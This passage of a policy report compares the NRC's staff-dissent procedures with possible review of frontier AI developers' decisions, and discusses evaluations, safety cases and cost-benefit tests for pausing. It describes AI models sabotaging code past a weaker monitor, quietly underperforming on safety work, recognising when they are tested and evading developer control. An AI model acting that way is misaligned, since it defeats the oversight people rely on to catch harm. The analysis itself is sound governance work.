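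The NRC tries to keep the worker's name from the operator, but it may disclose it in some cases, including urgent safety issues, court orders and investigations of wrongdoing or discrimination. Even if the NRC withholds the name, the operator may be able to work out who the worker is if, for example, only three people work on the pump that the NRC is asking about.

### How many allegations there are, and how many hold up

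The NRC received 261 allegations in 2024, compared with 268 the year before, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Each allegation usually contains one to three concerns. The agency substantiated 18 per cent of the concerns about reactors and 39 per cent of those about nuclear materials, a category that includes fuel factories, hospitals and radioactive consumer products. Some of the materials concerns were still open when the agency calculated that figure. The five-year averages were about 22 per cent for reactors and 47 per cent for materials.

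The NRC's record is not grounds for concluding that four in five technical objections from AI researchers would also fail, because most of the NRC's cases are not technical disagreements. The largest categories in 2024 were discrimination, deliberate rule-breaking and "chilling effect", the NRC's term for conditions that make workers feel unable to raise concerns. Engineering concerns were so few that the agency grouped them with 15 other categories, which together made up about a fifth of reactor issues. Companies themselves reported nearly half of the wrongdoing concerns.

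The discrimination figures are not very encouraging for a worker who fears dismissal. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had not substantiated any of the discrimination complaints made in 2024, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Only 41 per cent of the reactor complaints contained enough facts to suggest that an employer had punished someone for raising a concern.

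The NRC also uses the counts to look for problems at particular plants. The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* (2026) lists 21 allegations for the Saint Lucie plant in Florida in 2024, up from four in 2023. The agency looked more closely and confirmed that workers in the operations department were reluctant to raise concerns. An AI review body could do the same with little extra effort. If one developer's staff sent it ten objections in a year and a similar company's staff sent one, it would have reason to ask why, even if it had upheld none of them.

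### Differing professional opinions

An NRC employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion against a position the agency has already adopted in a signed document. The NRC's 2023 directive describes every stage of the process. The agency revised the program in March 2026, mainly to make it faster.

Employees normally have to discuss the disagreement with their managers before they file. The form then asks for:

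- the NRC's existing position and the document that contains it;
- the employee's own view, and what could happen if the agency does not adopt it;
- alternatives to the existing position;
- a rating of high, medium or low for urgency, safety significance and complexity;
- the expertise that reviewers will need, with the names of possible reviewers if the employee wants to suggest any.

Fully anonymous objections go elsewhere in the agency, but an employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to submit the form and relay messages.

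A program manager and the director of the Office of Enforcement screen the form. They can reject an objection the agency has already considered, unless there is significant new information. They must give the reason for any rejection. They may also bring the employee and the responsible manager together to look for a quick agreement.

If that fails, they set up a panel with the decision-maker and the employee. It normally has three members, including one from the employee's list if the employee provided a list. The chair is a senior official, usually from another office, and can never be the employee's direct supervisor or that supervisor's boss. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped form the disputed position.

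The panel writes a short summary of the issues and asks the employee to agree to it. This prevents the panel from answering an easier question than the one the employee asked. Panel members then read records and interview people. For very specialised subjects, they also consult outside experts, such as those at the national laboratories. They should ignore the employee's qualifications and possible motives.

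The panel's report goes to the decision-maker, who is normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document. The panel is fairly independent, but the decision-maker often has a stake in the original answer and does not have to follow the report. The decision-maker must send the employee a written decision, with enough explanation for an independent reader to understand it, and assign any follow-up work.

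An employee who disagrees has 15 business days to appeal to the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior career official, or to the commissioners for offices that report directly to them. The earlier decision-maker supplies a statement of views. The appeal decision is final, and contractors cannot appeal. Throughout the process, employees may work on their objection during paid time, but they must carry out the decision they object to. The directive does not automatically pause that decision, but if the danger looks immediate, managers act "as appropriate".

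The NRC's 2023 time goals were as follows:

| Stage | Goal in business days |
|---|---|
| Screening | 10 |
| Attempt at a quick agreement | 10 |
| Choosing the panel | 10 |
| Panel review and report | 75 |
| Written decision | 30 |
| Total | 135 |

An appeal could add 77 days, so an employee who used the whole process might wait most of a year even if everyone met the goals.

After the case closes, the NRC keeps the file for 30 years. Employees can ask it to publish the file, and managers decide whether that is appropriate. A later reviewer can find out that somebody predicted a problem and why the agency disagreed.

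### Non-concurrence

The non-concurrence process is for decisions the NRC has not yet made. According to an NRC presentation, employees can use it if they helped write or review a document still going through approval. The employee explains the objection on a form, the employee's supervisor adds their own view, and the agency then gives its evaluation and final position. The form accompanies the draft, so the official who signs the document can read the objection first.

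The NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* (2025) is a completed form from a dispute. GE-Hitachi, a reactor builder, had asked the NRC how it interpreted a safety rule that affected the BWRX-300, the company's small reactor design. Managers in the licensing division drafted a favourable reply. Three NRC staff members formally objected, with help from a fourth who was not on the list of people approving the letter.

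The employees argued that the reply contradicted about 50 years of consistent interpretation and relaxed a requirement without the public process that a rule change needs. They also warned that the reply could affect operating reactors, and suggested that companies could apply for an exemption instead. The NRC published the form with much of the technical detail removed. It recorded on the cover page that the employees "continued to non-concur" at the end of the process.

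Objections can also reach the commissioners this way. An NRC paper submitted for their approval proposes changes to reactor inspections and mentions a non-concurrence about how inspectors decide which problems are too minor to pursue. In March 2026, the commissioners approved what appears to be the same proposal and told staff to revise the criteria for that decision, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). It is unclear whether the objection influenced that instruction.

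### Did employees suffer for objecting, and did it work?

NRC rules forbid reprisals, but many employees who objected reported them. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of employees who had used the formal processes. Three quarters reported poor performance reviews after they objected, 63 per cent felt excluded from work activities, a quarter thought they had missed a promotion because they objected, and a quarter reported verbal abuse from supervisors or colleagues. Only 32 per cent said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding.

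The NRC's inspector general substantiated several of the claims about reviews, so disappointment at losing an argument cannot explain all of them. But people who lost may be more inclined to think that nobody listened, and a poor review can have other causes.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys of NRC staff in which only 15 per cent were willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and 53 per cent said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. The group, a frequent critic of the agency, noted that the NRC had intervened at nuclear plants where fewer workers feared retaliation than at the NRC itself.

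In January 2018, the NRC circulated a 100-page internal study of reprisal. Renee Pedersen, who wrote it, had managed both dissent processes for many years (Lochbaum, 2018, *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*). Congress later required the agency to report on how it was carrying out the resulting recommendations, and the NRC used the study when it revised its rules in 2023. These surveys all predate that revision, so they can't show whether it helped.

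There is less evidence on how often an objection changed a decision. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) describes a workshop and interviews with former NRC officials, including five former commissioners. A former branch chief recalled that without differing professional opinions, many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed. Other participants said that some employees do not expect to overturn anything and only want their view on record in case the issue comes up again. If so, a count of reversed decisions would understate the value of the process, though it would still be useful.

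### The March 2026 reform

The NRC introduced a much faster version of the Differing Views Program on 6 March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Non-concurrences historically took 59 business days, and the new target is 11 to 15. The target for differing professional opinions fell from 135 business days, which the agency did not always meet, to between 11 and 21.

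The NRC plans to save time in three ways. A new screening tool ranks each objection by its importance for safety, and more important ones receive more resources. Staff check whether the agency has already answered the same objection. The people assigned to a case work on it full time until they finish. Previously, they had to fit it around their normal jobs.

Mike King, the executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that the agency had been slow and that many of the objections were "not all that safety significant". In the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear licensing, Congress had also told the NRC to keep an objection's effect on schedules in proportion to its importance for safety. Lutz and Cole's participants largely agreed, saying that some cases had dragged on for years and taken specialists away from more serious problems. A fast answer also helps the objector, since a correct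 warning is of little use after the reactor has started.

But the process handles only about ten cases a year, or fewer, out of thousands of NRC decisions, so faster handling will save little staff time overall, although it could matter a lot to a company whose licence is waiting on one of those cases. The NRC tried the new system on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. Two cases are too few to show that the reviews were as thorough as before, and neither was a differing professional opinion. People also often object because they think an issue is more dangerous than their managers do, and if the screening tool initially ranks that issue too low, a serious objection will get the least attention.

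The reform also came while the White House was pressing the NRC to approve reactors faster. President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 set an 18-month limit on licensing decisions for new reactors, which the government enforces by restricting the fees the NRC can recover, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner who had publicly stressed the importance of the agency's independence.

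ProPublica obtained records of a meeting in which Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had joined the government through Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, told officials to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". Cohen and King both sit on the committee that oversees the rewrite of the NRC's rules. One NRC official told ProPublica that colleagues "think twice" before raising something that the industry or the White House would dislike. If that is common, the agency could receive fewer objections without making better decisions.

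The agency has also lost many experienced people. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that 510 employees had left in 16 months and only 59 had joined, as FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports. Those who left included senior specialists of the kind that normally chair or sit on a panel.

Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has said the agency remains an independent regulator and promised senators that reviews would stay rigorous. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article that defends the changes, quotes a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors found that most of the outside parties and NRC officials they interviewed were not worried about the agency's ability to ensure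 safety, and that nine in ten departures were retirements or resignations.

Political pressure makes the reform harder to judge, because a quick rejection could mean either that the objection was weak or that managers were in a hurry. But none of this proves that the pressure caused the reform, which Congress had asked for before Trump took office.

### An AI objection with two weeks to go

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer plans to start using a new model internally in ten working days. The model will write and run code for the company's own AI research, and a second, weaker model will monitor it for sabotage. A researcher tests the monitor on 40 deliberately sabotaged pieces of code, and it misses nine. The company's leaders decide to go ahead because engineers will also check the code. The researcher thinks the engineers are too busy to check it properly and sends an objection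 to a government review body that has copied the NRC's procedures.

Intake works well, and the NRC's form for differing professional opinions needs few changes. On the first day, an official logs the objection, confirms receipt and asks how much confidentiality the researcher wants. On the form, the researcher identifies the decision, explains what might go wrong and proposes an alternative, such as keeping the model away from the code for the company's security systems until the monitor improves. The official and the researcher then agree that the reviewers should judge whether the monitor and the engineers together would catch sabotage often enough.

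The timetable is the first serious problem. Under the NRC's 2023 goals, screening alone could take all ten days. Even under the fastest target in the 2026 reform, 11 business days, the answer would come the day after the model started work. A review that took the average time of the two pilot cases would finish just in time. The EU AI Office might still be deciding on the start date whether such a report fell within its powers.

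Screening objections by importance is also much harder for AI than at the NRC. Nuclear engineers can judge how much a faulty pump matters by using probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely a chain of failures is to cause an accident. AI researchers have no agreed way to estimate the likelihood of a disaster from nine missed acts of sabotage. If the screener guesses that the likelihood is low, the objection may get a brief reply from someone who has never examined a monitor. When an objection is plausible and the start date is this close, skipping this screening and going straight to a review would be safer.

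The panel could be ready on the third day if the AI body kept a list of people who already had security clearance and had declared their financial ties to developers. The NRC keeps a similar list of specialists, which it calls a Tiger Team, who can assess a new objection quickly. The researcher could also nominate one of the three members, provided the nominee had not helped to design the disputed safeguards.

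The lack of resident inspectors matters most at the next step, when the panel needs evidence. The NRC can ask an inspector who already works at the plant and knows the equipment to look at a pump. No government inspector works at the AI company, so the panel has to ask the company for the test results and the records of its code checks. AISI and its US counterpart could not force the company to answer, and asking for that particular test could reveal which researcher objected.

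POGO's objection to sending concerns back to the operator is stronger in the AI case than in the nuclear case, because the panel may have only the company's reply to compare with the researcher's account. Inspectors with permanent access could quietly check whether engineers read the code before approving it. Without such inspectors, the panel could at least ask the company to let it repeat the monitor test.

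Suppose the company cooperates, and by the eighth day the panel has the records and must decide whether the researcher is right. In many allegation cases, the NRC can compare what it finds with a regulation or the plant's licence. These standards don't settle every dispute, as the argument over GE-Hitachi's letter shows, but they give both sides a text to argue about. The AI company's equivalent is its own safety framework, which might require "effective monitoring" without giving a maximum number of misses. The panel can confirm that the monitor missed nine of 40, but "substantiated" would be a misleading verdict on whether the researcher is right. The panel would do better to report what it confirmed, what it inferred and how sure it is.

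On the tenth day, the panel's report is ready, and the review body sends its reasons to the researcher and the company. This step is easy to copy from the NRC, although the researcher's version may have to leave out other people's confidential information. However, an NRC office director who accepts a differing professional opinion can change the disputed position because it belongs to the NRC, whereas the decision to use the AI model belongs to the company. The government also has no licence application to hold up until it gets an answer. Unless a law or an agreement provides otherwise, the company can start using the model on schedule or even earlier.

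An appeal would come after the start date. It could still be worthwhile, because the company will probably use the model for months and can switch it off. But switching it off later would not remove any sabotage already in the code.

Non-concurrence fits this case better than either of the other processes, and a company could adopt it without waiting for a law. The researcher would attach the objection to the approval document, and the executive who approves internal use would have to answer it in writing before signing. This requires neither an inspector nor an agreed limit on missed sabotage. If the researcher later went to the government, the review body would already have both sides' arguments in writing. The company should let any employee with relevant knowledge file an objection, because the NRC's rule would exclude a researcher who had no part in preparing the approval document.

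## How reviewers could judge whether a decision is dangerous

The panel couldn't tell from the monitor's nine misses out of 40 alone whether the company in the hypothetical case was wrong to go ahead. It would also have to find out what the model can do, whether the safeguards hold, how likely serious harm is, what the downsides of a delay would be, and whether the company followed its own safety framework. These questions need different kinds of evidence, and a company that gives a reviewer enough access to answer one may not give enough to answer the rest.

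### What the model can do

The best evidence comes from testing the model directly, by setting it tasks and counting how often it succeeds. This requires access to the model, enough computing time for long attempts, and usually a version with the safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to. A reviewer who can't get access has to rely on the company's test results, and should ask how hard the tests were and how much effort the company put into getting the model's best performance.

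A recent example is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks and defence. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no planted way in. Each model's only goal was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems, and it had no human help.

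Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short one more. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with about 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The result is informative even with only 12 runs, because if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this simulation were below about 78 per cent, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be less than one in 20.

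AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy tests the second ability fairly directly.

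AISI also described the test's limits. The network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders. It was small, had no cloud services and lacked recent security updates, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. But AISI thought the models could probably do more than it had measured, since better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide might improve the results. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports.

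This is good evidence for the rating but much weaker evidence about whether releasing the models was dangerous, because customers get a version with the safeguards on. It also came late, about three months after OpenAI announced the rating for GPT-6 Astra.

An earlier outside test was more reassuring. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reported that the model could find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets but had not succeeded against fully hardened ones. The two evaluators used different targets, so both could be right. A success proves that a model can do something, but a failure may only mean that the tester gave it too little time or the wrong tools. AISI made a similar misjudgement when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in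 five hours*. Reviewers should therefore require stronger evidence for a claim that a model can't do something than for a claim that it can.

### Whether the safeguards hold

To answer this question, the reviewer needs access to the version of the model that people will use, with its filters and monitors running, and permission to try to get past them. The reviewer also needs the company's operating records, because a safeguard that performs well in a test may not be switched on everywhere.

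Anthropic disclosed a failure of this kind in August 2026. It runs classifiers, separate programs meant to block a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. They did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider who tested the public product during those months could have found the classifiers working. To discover the gap, a reviewer would have needed a list of every way people reached the models, and logs showing which safeguards ran on each.

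Interviews with staff are useful where a safeguard depends on people. In the hypothetical case, the monitor missed 22.5 per cent of 40 samples of sabotaged code, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 12 to 38 per cent. The company relies on its engineers to catch the rest. If they catch half of what the monitor misses, about 11 per cent of sabotage gets through. But engineers who know that a monitor has already passed the code may read it less carefully, and the company's policy documents won't show this. The panel could ask the engineers how long they spend on each check, compare their answers with the time stamps, and slip some sabotaged code into their normal work in a safe copy of the system.

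### How likely serious harm is

Reviewers have to judge the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened from evidence on capabilities and safeguards, because no test measures it directly. A safety case lays out that reasoning so that other people can check it. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim, such as "this model is safe enough for internal coding work", rests on narrower claims, each supported by test results, records or stated assumptions.

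A safety case makes a technical objection easier to judge, because the objector can name the claim they think is false and the reviewer can work out how much of the argument depends on it. The nine misses hardly matter if the company's case would hold without the monitor, for instance because the model can't reach anything important, but they may be enough to defeat the case if the monitor is the main safeguard.

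Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, has roughly this form. One section covers misalignment, where a model has aims or tendencies its developer did not intend. Its argument has eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others are that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment, and that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

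A reviewer should check whether the separate lines of evidence for a safety claim could all fail for the same reason. For example, Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that a model has undetected misalignment that is severe and affects its behaviour everywhere. It supports this with four weaker claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way the current models were trained, and tests of the finished models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each line of evidence would miss a badly misaligned model 30 per cent of the time. All four would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time if they fail independently, but 30 per cent of the time if a single cause makes them fail together. A model's ability to tell when it is being tested might be such a cause for at least some of them, and Anthropic lists among its report's limitations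 that this ability may be more common than the company believes.

### METR's review of Anthropic's claim

Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of 15 July 2026, having called it very low in February. METR examined the new claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which it published on 20 October.

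The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and judged whether its evidence and arguments supported the conclusion. They used no other source and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter any conclusion.

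METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But it agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. Jurkovic and colleagues also thought, based on examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

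The outside reviewers agreed that risk is low, but their most useful finding is why it is low. If the reason is that the models can't yet do enough damage, the conclusion will stop being true as they improve, and nobody can say exactly when. Working safeguards would give longer-lasting reassurance. The review also shows that a reviewer can accept a company's conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. METR had done something similar earlier in the year, after Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from one of its models automating research. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

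The main weakness of the October review is its limited access to evidence. A reviewer who sees only a document can find gaps in the argument, but can't discover a bad test result that the company left out. METR had a wider range of evidence when it reviewed an earlier assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk from the company's models at very low but not fully negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal documents, written answers from the company and interviews with staff, as well as drafts of the report. A government reviewer would need at least that much to deal with an employee's objection, because the objection will often be about something the official report doesn't mention.

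### Why research and internal use are harder to judge

Before a release, reviewers can usually test the finished model in nearly the form customers will get. Before training begins, there is no finished model to test, and the consequences of a line of research may depend on what the researchers discover. Experts who agree on every past result may therefore still disagree about the next model.

A model that only the company's staff use is also harder to judge because it has no record of public use. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, its confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. For an internal model, most of what is known about its behaviour is in the company's own logs.

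The possible harms are also less visible, because a model that does AI research could weaken a safety test or quietly do poor work on a safety project, and the damage might appear only in a later model. In its argument, Anthropic treats this gradual underperformance separately from other threats. For some kinds of misalignment, it also rates catastrophic harm from outside customers' use as unlikely compared with harm from internal use. If that is right, a review body that examined only releases would miss most of the risk from those kinds of misalignment.

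A company may also start using a model internally by degrees, without deciding to do so on any particular day. It might give the model to ten engineers, then to a whole department, and later let it change code without approval. OpenAI has created a fixed point for review by requiring an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use begins. A reviewer could ask for the results of that evaluation, but would also need to know what permissions the model has gained since.

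Outsiders can review how companies use AI internally if the companies cooperate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of progress and interviews with researchers. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

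The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, but said that publishing the details could help competitors go faster and so increase the risk. That is a reasonable worry about publication, but a weaker reason to keep the material from a government reviewer who can store it securely.

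### What the quarterly summaries would add

If the U.S. Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a review body could compare an objection with the company's latest quarterly summary of risk from internal use. If that summary had described the monitor in the hypothetical case as highly reliable, the reviewer would know to ask about that claim. Successive summaries would also show whether the company had raised its estimate of the risk or changed its reasoning.

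The summaries would probably lack the detail needed to settle an objection, because the bill doesn't require them to list the models in use or give test results. Three months is also a long time if development is twice as fast as it was a year ago. A model could go from a first trial to doing much of the company's coding between one summary and the next.

The bill's other provisions would make the summaries easier to check, at least for the very largest developers. An IVO would have to assess internal use as well as releases, report at least every six months and describe any material limits on what the developer let it see. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings or follow a significant change in risk. An employee's objection could prompt such an order, though the bill doesn't mention this.

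### Whether the company followed its framework

This question looks like the easiest of the five, because the reviewer compares what the company did with what it had promised. The evidence is the framework, the test results and the record of who approved the decision and why. The reviewer needs the version of the framework that applied when the decision was made. Anthropic's August report, for example, announced new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, so a reviewer who used the wrong version might reach the wrong answer.

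Even with the right version, the result can be a matter of judgement. METR had extensive non-public data when it examined Anthropic's conclusions about automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both findings can be true, because an early warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger. But if informed people can't agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company can go past it and an employee can object, both in good faith.

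Some decisions fall outside the rules. The critic Nathan Calvin has pointed out that a framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company's changes to its frameworks were necessary for flexibility. The blogger thezvi summarises the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### What a law could mean by "dangerous"

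The FRONTIER Act has a precise definition of the harm it is meant to prevent. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving help that isn't publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
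- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition requires the harm to come from a single incident. If a model helped criminals steal $1 million from each of 2,000 small firms in unconnected attacks, the total would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The definition also gives no probability at which a risk becomes "material". If one expert put the chance of a disaster at one in 100 and another put it at one in 1,000, each could think their own figure met the test, or both could think only the higher one did.

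The next test in the bill is whether the company has reduced the risk enough that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This test counts the good that a model might do in medicine or science, which a simple ban on risk would leave out. But the bill doesn't specify whose benefits count, so a company might argue that its own profits should.

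The test also compares total benefits with total harm, so it can allow an unnecessary risk. On a plain reading, a model with anticipated benefits worth $20 billion and an expected catastrophic harm of $2 billion would pass easily, even if another month's work costing $100 million would halve the risk. A reviewer considering an objection to next week's release usually needs to know whether that extra month is worth it.

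Legislators could choose other standards. A fixed ceiling on the probability of catastrophe would be simple to state, but there is no agreed method for calculating that probability for AI. A law could hold the company to its own framework, which is easier to enforce but depends on what the company chose to write. It could also require the company to show convincingly that the risk is acceptable, so a report like the one METR criticised in February might fail even if its conclusion were correct. This last standard favours caution when the evidence is poor, because the company would lose if neither side could prove its case. The bill sets a stricter test for stop orders, which require the risk to be "imminent".

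### What a delay would cost

A pause is worthwhile if the expected harm it avoids is greater than its cost. In symbols, a reviewer should favour a pause if

(p₀ − p₁) × H > C

where p₀ is the probability of a catastrophe if the company goes ahead now, p₁ is the probability if it first pauses to improve the safeguards, H is the harm that the catastrophe would do, and C is the cost of the pause.

The company holds much of the evidence about what would be lost by waiting, such as revenue forecasts, contracts and research plans, and it has a reason to exaggerate the loss. A reviewer would want the original records, interviews with the staff who made the forecasts, and an outside estimate of what customers and the public would lose. These losses can be substantial. In a reply that thezvi reprinted, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its first models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not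 make them generally available until June, when it had better cyber safeguards. He thought the delay had probably lost the company a large part of a lead of several months. He also said that many companies had used the time to secure their systems, which the reviewer should count as a benefit of delay.

Holding a model back avoids less harm if another company is about to release a similar one. The NCSC's Haigh cited AISI's finding that models anyone can download are four to six months behind the most advanced ones, so a pause much longer than that may add little protection against misuse. This argument is weaker for internal use, where the danger comes from what the model does inside one company.

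In an invented example, a company could pause for a month to improve its safeguards. The pause would cost $100 million and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $50 billion of damage. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely the catastrophe was to begin with:

| Chance of catastrophe without a pause | Expected harm avoided | Cost of the pause | Worth pausing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $2.5 billion | $100 million | Yes |
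| 1 per cent | $250 million | $100 million | Yes |
| 0.1 per cent | $25 million | $100 million | No |

The break-even point is 0.4 per cent. An expert who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and another who puts it at 0.1 per cent would both call it very unlikely. But they would give the company opposite advice, even if they agreed on every test result, the damage and the cost.

Averaging their estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the decision would then depend on which average the reviewer uses. The ordinary average is 0.55 per cent, which is high enough to make the pause worthwhile, but the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for small probabilities, is about 0.32 per cent, which is too low.

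The reviewer can make progress by splitting the probability into parts. For a misuse risk, these might be the chances that a capable attacker tries, that the safeguards fail, and that the attack then does catastrophic damage. If the experts differ mainly about the safeguards, another week of testing may bring them closer together. If they differ about whether a future model will turn against its developers, another week probably won't help. The reviewer should then report the range of estimates and the break-even point instead of a single figure, so that whoever makes the final decision can see that it depends on a guess.

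### How often the reviewer would be wrong

A reviewer can make two kinds of error: clearing a dangerous decision, or objecting to one that was safe enough. Suppose a reviewer examines 100 decisions like the one in the example. Ten carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is enough to justify a pause, and the other 90 carry a 0.1 per cent chance, which is not. The reviewer correctly objects to eight of the ten and wrongly objects to nine of the 90. It judges 89 of the 100 decisions correctly, but more than half of its 17 objections are mistaken.

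The review is still worthwhile if companies pause whenever the reviewer objects and would otherwise always have gone ahead. Each correct pause costs $100 million and avoids $250 million of expected harm, a gain of $150 million. Each mistaken pause costs the same but avoids only $25 million, a loss of $75 million. The eight correct pauses gain $1.2 billion and the nine mistaken ones lose $675 million, which leaves a net gain of $525 million before the cost of the reviews. If the reviewer wrongly objected to 18 safe decisions instead of nine, the result would be a net loss of $150 million.

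These figures depend heavily on the size of the disaster. If the disaster would do $500 billion of damage, a pause would be worthwhile even if the probability of disaster were 0.1 per cent, and none of the reviewer's objections would be mistaken. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill millions of people will therefore tolerate many more false alarms than someone who is mainly worried about expensive cyberattacks.

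Nobody knows the error rates of AISI, METR or any other AI reviewer, and it will take a long time to learn them from experience. If a reviewer clears a release with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, nothing terrible will happen 99 times out of 100, and the reviewer will appear to have been right. A better check would be to give reviewers practice cases with known answers, such as a mix of sound safety cases and ones with a serious flaw hidden in the evidence. The review body could publish how many flaws its staff found and how many sound cases they rejected. It could also record probabilities for smaller predictions, such as whether a model will pass a particular cyber range within six months, and check later how often it was right.

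## Who does the reviewing: independence, expertise and money

A reviewer who does well on practice cases may still misjudge a real one if the company under review controls the evidence, a minister wants a particular answer, or the right answer would expose the reviewer's own earlier mistake. A review body therefore needs to be independent of the company, the politicians above it and its own past advice. It also needs specialists who understand frontier models, and enough money to keep them.

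### How a reviewer loses its independence

Taxpayers fund AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office, but a company can still influence a reviewer that has no legal right to the evidence. The company can give testers two days with a model instead of two weeks, or put off a meeting about an awkward result. Even without a threat, a reviewer who wants early access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one, and so does a specialist who hopes to work for the company later.

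Politicians can make a reviewer ineffective by ignoring its findings. In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, for nearly three weeks on national security grounds, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. CAISI, as it was then called, apparently tested the model days before the block, but the results seem to have counted for little. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders.

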